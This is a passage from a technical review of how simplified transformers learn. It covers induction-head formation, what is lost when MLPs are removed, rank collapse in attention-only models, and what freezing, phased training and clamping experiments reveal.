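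The proof uses symmetry. If a rotation leaves the data distribution unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Some blocks of the gradient must therefore stay the same under every rotation and reflection. Flipping the sign of one coordinate flips the signs of the off-diagonal entries in its row and column, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates swaps two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Each of these blocks is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. Some other blocks must be zero, and blocks that compare positions can have a second number, which links an item's position to its label's position. Weights that start at zero fit this structure, and every update preserves it, so 3 numbers describe the first attention layer, 12 the second and 4 the output layer.

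In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. The first, $\alpha$, makes each label attend to its own item. The second, $\beta$, makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and the third, $\gamma$, turns that label into the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner than when they trained all 19. This shows that the induction head can form without the other 16, but the evidence is experimental and isn't part of the proof.

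For their second theorem, Muşat and colleagues therefore assumed that only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change, that training follows gradient flow, that the input vectors are orthogonal, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. They proved that $\gamma$ passes 0.5 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time $\gamma$ takes to pass 0.5 is proportional to $N$, the number of pairs, and the time the complete induction head takes to form is proportional to $N^2$.

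These times follow from how weak the useful signal is at the start:

- **The output, $\gamma$.** Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the context. The right label is in that average, but its share is only about $1/N$.
- **Matching, $\beta$.** Each label also retrieves a little of its own item, because the first layer averages over all the tokens up to that point. The tenth label is the 20th token, so its item has a weight of 1/20. For the last label the weight is $1/(2N)$, and the second layer dilutes this signal by roughly another factor of $N$.
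- **Attention to the item, $\alpha$.** Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, better attention in the first layer immediately improves the output, so $\alpha$ rises quickly.

The order matches the one Bietti and colleagues observed. Here it follows from the equations, but the researchers first used experiments to decide which three numbers to keep.

### From a traced circuit to an eight-parameter model

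In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) started with a fuller model and later simplified it. The initial model was a transformer with two layers of one head each, MLPs, normalisation and trainable embeddings. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ ten-state Markov chains.

The model could either estimate the transition probabilities from the context, as an induction head does, or recognise which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities from the weights. To find the circuits involved, the researchers replaced the vector passing along each connection between components with its average over many sequences. They kept the connections whose replacement changed the predictions most, then tested whether this circuit could work alone.

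With many chains, the model formed an induction head. Its queries, keys and values came mainly from the first MLP, although an induction head does not require an MLP. With few chains, the first head again attended to the previous state, but the second head averaged over the whole sequence. Because the first MLP had encoded each pair of neighbouring states, this average identified the chain, and the second MLP used it to recall that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues moved the average from one sequence into another, the model's predictions followed the first sequence's chain. Finding a head that attends to the previous token therefore does not show that a model contains an induction head.

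Whether the model memorised the chains or used an induction head depended on which circuit formed first, and the outcome changed at about 94 chains. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain in use made memorising easier and raised the threshold tenfold. Slightly above the threshold, the model first formed an induction head but later switched to memorising. The researchers estimate that it would never switch with more than about 7,000 chains.

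To explain how the induction head forms, Gibson and colleagues simplified the model for unlimited chains. They fixed the embeddings, removed the value matrices and the first MLP, and gave attention a separate score for distance. They replaced the final MLP with a weighted mixture of four simple predictions. Because the ten states are statistically interchangeable, each remaining block of weights reduces to one number, which leaves eight independent parameters apart from the distance scores.

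Training the reduced model reproduced the full model's plateau and sudden drop. Two numbers dominated the change: $\beta$, the strength of matching in the second layer, as in Muşat and colleagues' model, and $\delta$, the strength of attention to the previous state in the first layer. While both are near zero, attention is uniform and the model can predict only from overall frequencies.

A rough calculation suggests that this starting point is a saddle, where the loss first changes through the product $\beta\delta$. As in the earlier two-weight example, both numbers could then grow in either direction as long as they had the same sign, but only positive values make an induction head. A more careful calculation finds two small effects that push both numbers in the positive direction:

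$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N}.$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ is roughly $\ln N+0.58$, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains. With ten states, $F$ is about 0.08.

The push on $\delta$ exists because, averaged over random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to match the state before the current one. Attending to the previous state therefore helps a little even without a second layer. The push on $\beta$ comes from the uniform average in the first layer. At a position just after an earlier copy of the current state, that average contains slightly more of that state than usual, which gives the second layer a weak signal to match. Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation for $\delta$ by randomly replacing the second-to-last state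 in each sequence. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of time rather than linearly.

The time until the drop is roughly proportional to $N/\ln N$. Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 1,024 states multiplies this time by about 3.3, compared with 16 for the same increase in Muşat and colleagues' task. Much of the difference comes from the data. Muşat and colleagues' context contains only one useful label, which becomes a smaller share of the context with each additional pair. In a Markov sequence with ten possible states, about a tenth of the positions follow a copy of the current state, so a longer sequence also contains more useful examples.

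The $N/\ln N$ rule applies when the model predicts only the state after a sequence of fixed length. If it learns to predict every state along the way, as language models do, the theory gives about $2N/(\ln N)^2$. Gibson and colleagues found that this also held in a more standard architecture with trainable embeddings and separate query, key and value matrices, provided they used plain stochastic gradient descent and scores for distance. More complex optimisers and positional encodings had effects that the theory does not capture.

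## What is lost when the MLP is left out?

Most of the models described so far have no MLP or only a heavily simplified one. Leaving out the MLP removes most of a block's weights and a nonlinearity, and it makes attention easier to study on its own. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) studied how attention responds to more training data. They froze GPT-2's embeddings and trained one layer with one head, which left 2.4 million trainable weights. An MLP of GPT-2's usual width would have added 4.7 million more, and they could no longer have attributed the results mainly to attention.

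The MLP is also harder to interpret than attention. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head used, whereas the activation of a hidden unit is a number with no obvious meaning. Some researchers freeze the MLP at its random starting weights instead of removing it, which keeps the nonlinearity but stops the MLP from learning.

### Combining features and storing facts

Suppose a model has to complete sentences such as "In the morning Ada drinks". Ada drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, and Ben does the opposite. In a model with one layer, one head and no MLP, each word adds a fixed amount to tea's lead over coffee. If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts for Ada and Ben, and $m$ and $e$ those for morning and evening (including the words that all the sentences share), the model needs

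$$a+m>0,\qquad b+e>0,\qquad a+e<0,\qquad b+m<0 .$$

The first two conditions require $a+b+m+e$ to be positive and the last two require it to be negative, so no weights can satisfy them all. The softmax doesn't change this, because multiplying the lead by the softmax's positive denominator again gives a sum with one term per word.

An MLP solves the problem. If attention has collected the words into one vector, with a 1 for each word present, the hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{Ada}}+x_{\text{morning}}-1)$ is active only when both words occur. The MLP's output matrix can link that unit to "tea", and four such units store all four facts. A second attention layer could also combine the words, so the limit applies to this small model and not to attention in general.

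Many facts have this form, since a subject and a relation together determine an answer. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, note that studies of trained language models have found facts mainly in the MLPs. To explain how the facts get there, they analysed a model with one softmax head, a merged key-query matrix and a ReLU MLP. They trained the MLP's first layer and kept its second layer fixed. Each training sentence contains irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in", and an answer.

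Under certain conditions, training provably brings the loss close to its minimum. Attention learns to suppress the irrelevant context, and the MLP learns features that link subjects, relations and answers. Both parts have to learn, because the context token's vector is much longer than the others and would dominate them if attention stayed uniform.

The model may still fail to answer a question about a fact it has stored. In Xu and Chen's setup, a question contains the subject and a question marker but omits the relation phrase the model has learned to rely on. Fine-tuning on some questions can teach the model to treat the marker like the relation phrases. Suppose a relation has 100 phrases and each fact appeared with two of them. Fine-tuning on 10 facts then covers at most 20 phrases, and facts learned only through the others may remain inaccessible. If each fact appeared with five phrases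 and fine-tuning uses 100 facts, the chance of missing any given phrase is below 1%. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B followed the predicted trends.

A transformer can store facts without an MLP. Xu and Chen cite earlier theory on factual recall in a one-layer attention-only model, and the associative memories of Bietti and colleagues were also attention matrices. An attention-only model can therefore show how a transformer could store facts, but it may store them in a different place than a full-scale model does.

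### What an MLP adds to in-context regression

The standard regression task draws each hidden rule from a distribution with mean zero, so the rules have no component in common. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, gave the rules a shared nonzero mean and found that linear attention alone could not make full use of it.

Suppose the hidden slopes vary around 10, and a prompt contains the pairs (1, 11) and (2, 22) and the query 4. The right answer is 44. A gradient step of size 0.3 from a slope of zero gives a slope of $0.3\cdot27.5=8.25$ and a prediction of 33. A step of the same size from a slope of 10 only has to fit the residuals 1 and 2, and it gives a slope of 10.75 and a prediction of 43.

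Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that a block of linear attention followed by a linear MLP can take a gradient step from any fixed starting rule, and that the best such block effectively does so. The residual connection carries the query to the MLP. If the tasks share a rule such as multiplying by 10, the MLP can apply it to the query and add the result to the answer. Without the MLP, the residual connection contributes nothing to the answer, because the model's answer is the number in the query token's output slot, which starts at zero. Attention then has to reconstruct the shared rule from the examples in the prompt, which introduces noise.

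For $M$ examples and inputs with independent entries of variance 1, the attention-only layer's extra squared error is at least

$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2,$$

where $\beta^*$ is the average rule. One of the settings in the paper has 20 input entries, 40 examples and an average of 10 for each entry of the rule. The extra error is then at least 32.5. Ignoring the prompt and always applying the average rule would give an error of only 20, so even the best attention-only layer does worse than that. The bound is zero when the average rule is zero, which is why the earlier regression studies did not run into the problem.

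The MLP here is linear. It helps because it can read both the query's inputs and output slot, and any linear output layer with the same access would give the same benefit. Some of what a simplified model loses without its MLP may therefore be easy to restore.

Linear attention alone cannot represent a nonlinear rule such as $\text{ReLU}(w^\top x)$. For a given set of examples, it always gives opposite predictions for the queries $x$ and $-x$, but the right answers might be 2 and 0. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* therefore adds a nonlinear MLP to linear attention. The paper proves that, when the input size, prompt length, number of prompts and number of hidden units all grow together, the model has the same error as one that uses a polynomial of limited degree as the MLP's activation function.

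In simulations with 80-entry inputs and ReLU targets, the model with the MLP beat linear attention, but this required training the MLP's first layer. With random first-layer weights, the MLP brings no improvement in many cases. Larger training steps on that layer helped when the hidden rules tended to point in a shared direction, but not when all directions were equally likely. The researchers merged the attention weights with the MLP's first layer and trained the result for a single gradient step, so the study can't show how attention and the MLP would influence each other over longer training.

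### Folding attention into the MLP

*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies that interaction by solving for attention in terms of the MLP. It restores the MLP and the residual connection, which the same group's earlier paper, *Scan and Snap*, left out.

Suppose token $l$ has frequency $x_l$ in the context and attention score $z_l$. Leaving out the softmax's denominator, its attention weight is $b_l=x_le^{z_l}$. The embeddings are at right angles to one another, so hidden unit $k$ has a separate weight $v_{kl}$ for each token. Let $g_k$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if the input to unit $k$ increased. Gradient flow then gives

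$$\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt}=E[g_kb_l],\qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt}=E\Big[\sum_kg_kv_{kl}b_l\Big]=\sum_kv_{kl}\frac{dv_{kl}}{dt}.$$

The last expression is the time derivative of $\tfrac12\sum_kv_{kl}^2$. If all weights start at zero, it follows that

$$z_l=\tfrac12\sum_kv_{kl}^2 .$$

How strongly the hidden units use a token determines its attention score, so the equations for attention are no longer needed. With a full softmax, the formula has a correction term and requires further assumptions. In tests with a linear activation function, the predicted scores still correlated closely with the real ones.

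For a single linear hidden unit, and assuming that the training signal from later layers stays constant, the remaining equation is

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt}=\Delta_l\,e^{v_l^2/2},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is larger for tokens that are frequent and informative. Growth speeds itself up, so the leading token wins. If $\Delta$ is 2 for one token and 1 for another, the first weight grows without limit by time 0.63, when the second has reached only 0.67. Attention becomes sparse, as in *Scan and Snap*.

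A nonlinear unit can instead settle on a pattern of target weights $\mu_l$. Near that pattern, the equation is approximately

$$\frac{dv_l}{dt}\propto(\mu_l-v_l)\,e^{v_l^2/2}.$$

Larger weights still grow faster, but now they stop at their targets and the smaller ones can catch up. The following results are for two equally frequent tokens with targets of 3 and 2.

| Time | Weight on token A | Weight on token B | B's share of attention |
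|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7% |

Attention first becomes sparse and then partly spreads out again. How much it spreads out again depends on the targets. The simplified derivation in *JoMA* uses a target pattern of length 1. With such a pattern, the speeds near the targets can differ by a factor of at most 1.65, so attention would spread out again much less than in this example.

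Tian and colleagues suggest that this order of learning helps deeper models find hierarchies. A layer first groups tokens that often occur together, and its hidden units come to represent the groups. The next layer can then combine the groups, while weaker links between individual tokens form later. When they trained three-layer transformers on synthetic data with a hidden hierarchy, they found hidden units that closely matched the lowest-level groups, with average correlations of 0.94 to 1.00, and less closely matched the next level, at 0.55 to 0.81. Their argument about hierarchies is qualitative because their equations cover one layer at a time.

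In one-layer models trained on WikiText, attention sparsity changed as the theory predicted. With a high learning rate, attention stayed extremely sparse, and the runs that matched the theory had the lowest validation loss. The pattern was weaker in the language models OPT and Pythia. The theory treats attention scores as independent numbers and keeps the embeddings fixed, so it leaves out the shrinking embeddings that spread attention out again in Chen and colleagues' model.

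### Why pure attention collapses with depth

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2021 proof by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas about transformers that have neither MLPs nor residual connections. As depth increases in these models, the table of token vectors approaches rank one, so every token's vector gets closer to being a multiple of the same vector. The proof does not cover attention-only models that keep residual connections.

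Softmax attention can make token vectors more alike because it computes weighted averages. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged, and each token gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. After one layer the vectors are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so the difference between their first entries has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the attention weights stayed the same, the difference would fall to 0.16 after two layers and 0.06 after three.

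In fact it shrinks much faster, because similar tokens also receive similar scores. If scores are proportional to dot products, the difference $D$ changes from layer to layer according to

$$D_{\text{new}}=D\tanh(0.42D^2).$$

It falls from 0.4 to 0.03 and then to 0.000008. By then the model can barely tell the two tokens apart.

A residual connection prevents this by adding the original vectors back. After one layer the vectors in the example become (1.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 1.7), which are further apart than before. The model can also set a head's output to zero and pass its input on unchanged. An MLP can enlarge small differences, but it applies the same function at every position, so it cannot separate two vectors that have become identical.

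The collapse is therefore not an objection to the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, which keep their residual connections. The model in *Scan and Snap* has no residual connection, but it has only one layer, so it never repeatedly averages its own outputs.

### Attention-only models that perform well

Wang and colleagues trained two deep attention-only models with residual connections on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. One uses ordinary multi-head attention, and the other replaces the separate query, key and value matrices with a single matrix per head. They then tested both models, without further training, on predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a missing word from ten options (the Children's Book Test, or CBT).

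| Model | Weights | LAMBADA accuracy | CBT common nouns | CBT names | WikiText loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, shared matrices | 102 million | 25% | 80% | 74% | 4.65 |
| Attention only, shared matrices | 182 million | 29% | 84% | 77% | 4.22 |
| Attention only, ordinary heads | 122 million | 38% | 86% | 82% | 4.19 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 40% | 87% | 84% | 4.13 |

The attention-only model with ordinary heads came within two percentage points of GPT-2 on all three accuracy tests. Its loss on the Penn Treebank, another text collection, was lower than GPT-2's (5.52 against 5.75). It learned in-context linear regression almost as well as GPT-2, although GPT-2 learned faster during language training. Wang and colleagues conclude that MLPs contribute only marginal gains.

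The comparison is evidence only that attention can replace MLPs when it gets their share of the weights. Removing the MLPs from GPT-2 would leave about 67 million weights, so an MLP-free model with 122 million must have additional attention weights, equivalent to more than 20 extra attention layers at GPT-2's width. This is different from leaving the MLP out of a one-layer model. The two accuracy benchmarks mostly test how well a model uses a passage it is given. Neither directly tests recall of facts from training, the ability that researchers most often attribute to MLPs.

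On ImageNet, an attention-only model with 15 million weights reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer with 22 million. The version with shared matrices and 22 million weights reached 71.7%, well below the 79.5% of CRATE, a related model with 39 million.

Wiegand and colleagues offer weaker support. They did not train a version with an MLP, and cite earlier work by Bermeitinger and colleagues for the claim that removing it does little harm. They also argue that their results were limited by a shortage of data rather than by the model's small size. A published scaling formula predicts a loss of 3.37 for their 134 million training tokens if model size were unlimited, and 2.96 for a model of 40 million weights if data were unlimited. But most of those 40 million weights are in the frozen output matrix. For the 2.4 million weights they trained, the second figure rises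 to 3.67, which suggests that model size was the tighter limit.

### A defence of leaving the MLP out

Some researchers analyse a model without an MLP to explain experiments on transformers that have one. Ali (2026) does this in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* and explicitly defends the choice. The task uses eight rules, each of which rearranges a set of 16 symbols, and the model must apply two rules in turn. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of rules, so a model that only memorises those pairs fails on the other 19.

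The timing of weight decay made a large difference. A two-layer transformer trained without weight decay got 15% of the new pairs right. Using weight decay during only the first quarter of training left accuracy at 15%, but using it during only the second quarter raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as using it throughout.

To explain this, Ali replaces the transformer with a formula that has a path for memorising and a path for reasoning:

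$$f=M_{ij}e_k+(u_j^\top W_2u_i)\,W_1e_k .$$

Here $e_k$ represents the symbol, $u_i$ and $u_j$ represent the two rules, and $M_{ij}$ is a separate lookup matrix for each pair. Since $M_{ij}$ is a single matrix, its learning speed does not depend on the initial weight scale $\gamma$. The reasoning path multiplies $W_1$ and $W_2$, so it learns at a speed proportional to $\gamma^2$. Halving $\gamma$ therefore makes the model learn to reason four times more slowly but does not change how fast it memorises. According to the theory, after the model has memorised the training pairs and before reasoning has developed, weight decay weakens the memorised answers and lets reasoning take over.

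Ali accepts that real transformers memorise mainly in their MLPs, but argues that adding an MLP would not change the two speeds because the MLP in the experiments has a single layer. However, the MLPs in the model Ali trained have a hidden layer four times as wide as the token vectors, so they need one matrix to expand the vector and another to shrink it again. By the theory's own reasoning, memorising through this product of two matrices would also slow down with $\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ would slow both paths equally. Normalisation and the AdamW optimiser (a form of Adam with weight decay) also affect these speeds, so only an experiment could settle how they compare.

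A more basic problem is that the reasoning path cannot give different symbols as answers for different pairs of rules, which the task requires. The expression $u_j^\top W_2u_i$ is a single number, so for a given symbol, changing the pair of rules changes only the scale and sign of the vector $W_1e_k$ that the path produces.

The theory also predicts that weight decay near the end of training should have no effect, yet using it only in the last quarter gave 74% accuracy. Timing still matters in small transformers with MLPs, and Ali reproduced the effect with four layers and with a different optimiser. But Ali did not train a version without MLPs, or vary the initial scale of the MLPs separately from that of attention. Either experiment would test whether the explanation holds without the MLPs, which the theory omits.

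## What does freezing part of the network show?

Theorists often freeze part of a transformer to make a proof possible. Experimenters freeze a part to learn what it contributes, or they clamp some of the network's internal activity, holding it at chosen values during training, to test cause and effect. A frozen part can still behave differently as training continues, because its inputs change as the rest of the network learns. The rest of the network may also learn to perform the frozen part's function.

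### Training in phases

In their proofs about induction heads, Bietti and colleagues and Nichani and colleagues each train one matrix at a time in a prescribed order. Han and Ghoshdastidar studied which order works for their symbol-detection model, with its attention vector $\alpha$ and output vector $\beta$, on strings of any length.

Training only the output layer fails because attention is then the same whatever the target is. Suppose attention is uniform and only the target has a nonzero output weight. A weight of 4 gives the right output for a two-symbol string that contains the target once, since $4\cdot\tfrac12-1=1$. For a 100-symbol string that contains it once, the same weight gives $4\cdot\tfrac1{100}-1=-0.96$, which has the wrong sign.

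Attention has to learn to pick out the target, but it gets its training signal through the output layer. With $\gamma_i$ for the total attention on symbol $i$, $f$ for the model's output and $y$ for the correct answer, gradient descent changes $\alpha_i$ in proportion to

$$E\Big[(y-f)\,\gamma_i\Big(\beta_i-\sum_j\beta_j\gamma_j\Big)\Big].$$

If all the output weights are equal, the inner bracket is zero and attention does not change. Unequal weights provide a signal, but they may not favour the target. Han and Ghoshdastidar studied an alphabet of at least nine symbols with attention that starts uniform. They proved that for any initial output weights, there is some target for which one attention step followed by any amount of output training leaves a substantial error.

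A single output step at the start solves the problem. If all the weights start at zero, this step raises each symbol's output weight in proportion to the symbol's average share of a string, with strings that lack the target counted as zero. With 50 symbols, the target's weight becomes about 2.04 times as large as any other. One attention step can then single out the target, and further output training brings the error as low as desired.

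However, the theorem requires a very large attention step size, nearly 40,000 with 50 symbols, an output step size of 10 and an error limit of 0.1. The proof therefore shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, but it does not describe the small steps of ordinary training.

### When phases resemble joint training

Training in phases should be a good approximation if the frozen part would hardly have changed anyway. In an experiment with 50 symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together and found that attention barely changed for the first 30 steps, while the output layer learned to separate the target from the other symbols. Attention then took about 100 more steps to concentrate on the target.

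On four of five other tasks, the three-phase schedule also matched the test results of joint training. These included a simplified induction task and a regression task in which only one token matters. On the induction task, the schedule reached 100% accuracy, whereas taking the attention step first gave 26%.

The exception was a task in which a string must contain both target symbols. The model had four heads, and the three-phase schedule reached 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for joint training and 94% for training attention alone. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights may already favour a target symbol, so attention can start learning immediately. The order of training may therefore matter less in wider models.

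Phased and joint training can reach similar final results by different paths. In a task that depends on whether a string's first and last symbols match, the output weights came close to their ideal direction in the first output-layer step of phased training, but approached it slowly under joint training. On the original task, joint training also made the target's output weight overshoot and then fall back, which cannot happen while the output layer is frozen. Researchers can use phased training to show that one part needs another to learn first, but not to predict how long each part will take when they learn together.

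### Four versions of a Llama-style model

In their freezing experiments, Dong and colleagues compared a standard model of the Llama design with three altered versions:

- **Frozen MLP.** The MLP weights keep their random starting values.
- **Frozen query and key.** The query and key matrices keep their random starting values, but the value matrices and MLPs learn.
- **Random mixing.** A fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights, so each position combines earlier positions in the same way for every input. The value matrices and MLPs still learn.

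In the retrieval task, the model sees a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must give the matching value. An induction head can solve this task. In the memorisation task, the model must store about 262,000 random associations, each worth 9 bits.

| Version | Retrieval accuracy | Associations memorised | Trainable weights (memorisation) | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
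| Standard | 100% | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLP | 100% | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen query and key | 97.01% | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Random mixing | 11.24% | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

The retrieval results show that attention must depend on the input, but that its query and key matrices need little or no training. Dong and colleagues inspected the model with frozen query and key matrices and found that it had formed an induction head. But in a separate test with two layers, accuracy with frozen queries and keys dropped when lists could contain 40 pairs, while the versions with trainable ones still solved the task. Random mixing already performed poorly at 20 pairs.

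Freezing the MLP reduced memorisation the most, partly because it halves the number of trainable weights. But each remaining trainable weight also stored 62% less. Freezing the query and key matrices removes only 8% of the trainable weights, yet the model memorised 31% fewer associations. Dong and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens mostly in the MLPs, and that attention also contributes. The standard model memorised everything it was given, so its capacity might be higher than 2.98 bits per weight.

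For language modelling, the results are reported as log perplexity, which is the same as the average cross-entropy loss. On Wikipedia text, it was 2.78 for the standard model, 3.07 with frozen query and key matrices, and 3.73 with random mixing. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 16, 22 and 42. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. On educational web pages, the gap between the first two was smaller (3.05 and 3.16), while random mixing reached 4.08.

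Random mixing was enough for several other tasks. Models that used it added ten-digit numbers and did addition modulo 599 with perfect accuracy, and they classified 93% of Yelp reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 91% for the standard model. Dong and colleagues propose using random mixing to test whether a task needs attention that adapts to the input. But a model could also fail because it has too few random matrices. On a task about balanced parentheses, raising the number of heads from 4 to 256 increased accuracy from 78% to 92%.

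### Why frozen attention can still learn

An induction head can form even if its query and key matrices are frozen, because attention also depends on the vectors those matrices multiply. Suppose a frozen head scores each earlier token by the dot product of its vector and the current token's. The current token has the vector (1, 0), "Ada" has (0, 1) and "met" has (1, 0), so "Ada" scores 0 and "met" scores 1. If the head attends only to these two words, "Ada" gets 27% of the attention. If training then changes the vector for "Ada" to (3, 1), its score rises to 3 and its share to 88%.

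The same applies to language models. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), researchers further trained models with 0.6 billion weights on long texts while freezing the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention layer. They note that attention patterns could still adapt because the vectors entering attention changed and the gains in the query and key normalisation remained trainable.

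In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention layer and MLP at random values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding matrix. A two-layer model with vectors of length 1,024 reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, retrieval and balanced parentheses. In the retrieval task, its random heads produced attention patterns like those of an induction head.

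Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in a transformer before training and need only a suitable encoding of the input. But finding that encoding is an essential part of learning. When they trained only the unembedding matrix, the model got 0.4% of new modular addition problems right.

"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" explains the successes by subspace selection: the trained embeddings steer the network's activity into a few directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. The paper tests this by training the embeddings of random transformers to imitate small target transformers. The error rose sharply as the length of the target's vectors grew from 12 to 16 and then 32, even though the imitating models could be much wider. Direct measurements of the models' activity were less consistent. On modular addition, ten directions accounted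 for 64% of the variation after the first layer of the random model, compared with 22% in a fully trained one. On retrieval, they accounted for 30% in the random model and 84% in the trained one.

Training only the embeddings and unembedding of a random transformer works poorly when the model has to store many facts. In a two-layer model with vectors of length 128, this method stored 0.41 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.88 for full training. On TinyStories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights reached a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

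Dong and colleagues found that a random transformer's accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight, while their random-mixing model stayed at 100%. They attribute the drop to the random layers making token vectors too similar. But the random-mixing model also has trainable MLPs, so its success does not show that better mixing alone would solve the problem.

### How the rest of the model compensates

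Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, fixed the attention patterns themselves, so that they no longer depended on the input. They chose the quarter of the heads whose patterns varied least between texts and replaced each head's pattern with its average. This raised perplexity by 8.2% when done to a fully trained model with 124 million weights, but raised final perplexity by only about 0.7% when done between 25% and 60% of the way through training. This suggests that the rest of the model can compensate for most of the damage if it has time to adapt.

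In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) found similar compensation between layers. They trained models with 500 million weights in which each altered head learned a single attention pattern and used it for every text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly doubled, from 38 to between 79 and 85, when every layer had such heads, but was about 39 when only alternate layers had them.

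A model can do well on average and still fail a particular test. In one version, Xue and colleagues kept standard attention only in the last of the 24 layers. Perplexity stayed close to normal, but accuracy on the LAMBADA last-word test fell to zero.

Freezing a part from the start shows how well a model can learn without training that part, while altering the part after training shows how much the model has come to depend on it. Neither result alone shows what the part does during ordinary training.

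### Clamping activity during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, clamped activity to find out why induction heads appear suddenly. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of handwritten character images and labels. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a random label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give the matching image's label. At first it guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss dropped and accuracy reached 99.99%.

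The earlier two-weight model, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, shows how clamping can separate interacting parts. When both weights start at 0.01, $a$ grows slowly at first because its gradient has a factor of $b$, which is still small. Clamping $b$ at its final value of 1 throughout training removes this delay. A common alternative is to train normally, save checkpoints, and set $b$ to 1 only when measuring the loss at each checkpoint.

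| Time | Loss in normal training | Same run, with $b$ set to 1 at each checkpoint | Loss with $b$ clamped throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The checkpoint measurements still show a slow start, because $b$ delayed $a$'s learning during that run. Only clamping shows that $a$ learns quickly and smoothly by itself.

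Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a single induction head. For example, they clamped matching by giving the correct label all of the head's attention, so the model only had to learn to copy that label to the output.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
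| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop |
| The first layer's contribution and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Copying | The first layer's contribution and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

Researchers who froze parts of the network concluded that the sudden drop in loss comes mainly from three interacting processes: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching, and copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two. Changes to the data also supported separating matching from copying, since more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the induction head.

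Freezing trained weights would have been an inadequate substitute for clamping. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a finished model and trained a new second layer, the second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random initialization. First layers from other initializations did the same job, but presumably wrote their results in directions that the new second layer was not yet set up to read.

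Redundancy can also mislead researchers who only remove parts from a trained model. In the full model with eight heads per layer, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone achieved 98% accuracy. The other heads could replace it, so the small effect of removing it did not mean it was unimportant.

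Clamping can itself disturb learning. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token changed the timing of the drop only slightly, but forcing all eight to do so slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads normally help the second layer learn to copy, and that the clamp prevented this.

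## Do merged matrices, a single head or linear attention change how the model learns?

Using one head, merging the key and query matrices, and removing the softmax may change how a transformer learns, even though a model with all three simplifications can still solve in-context linear regression. Two models that can compute the same function may learn it in different ways, and sometimes they end up with different functions after training.

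### Separate key and query matrices

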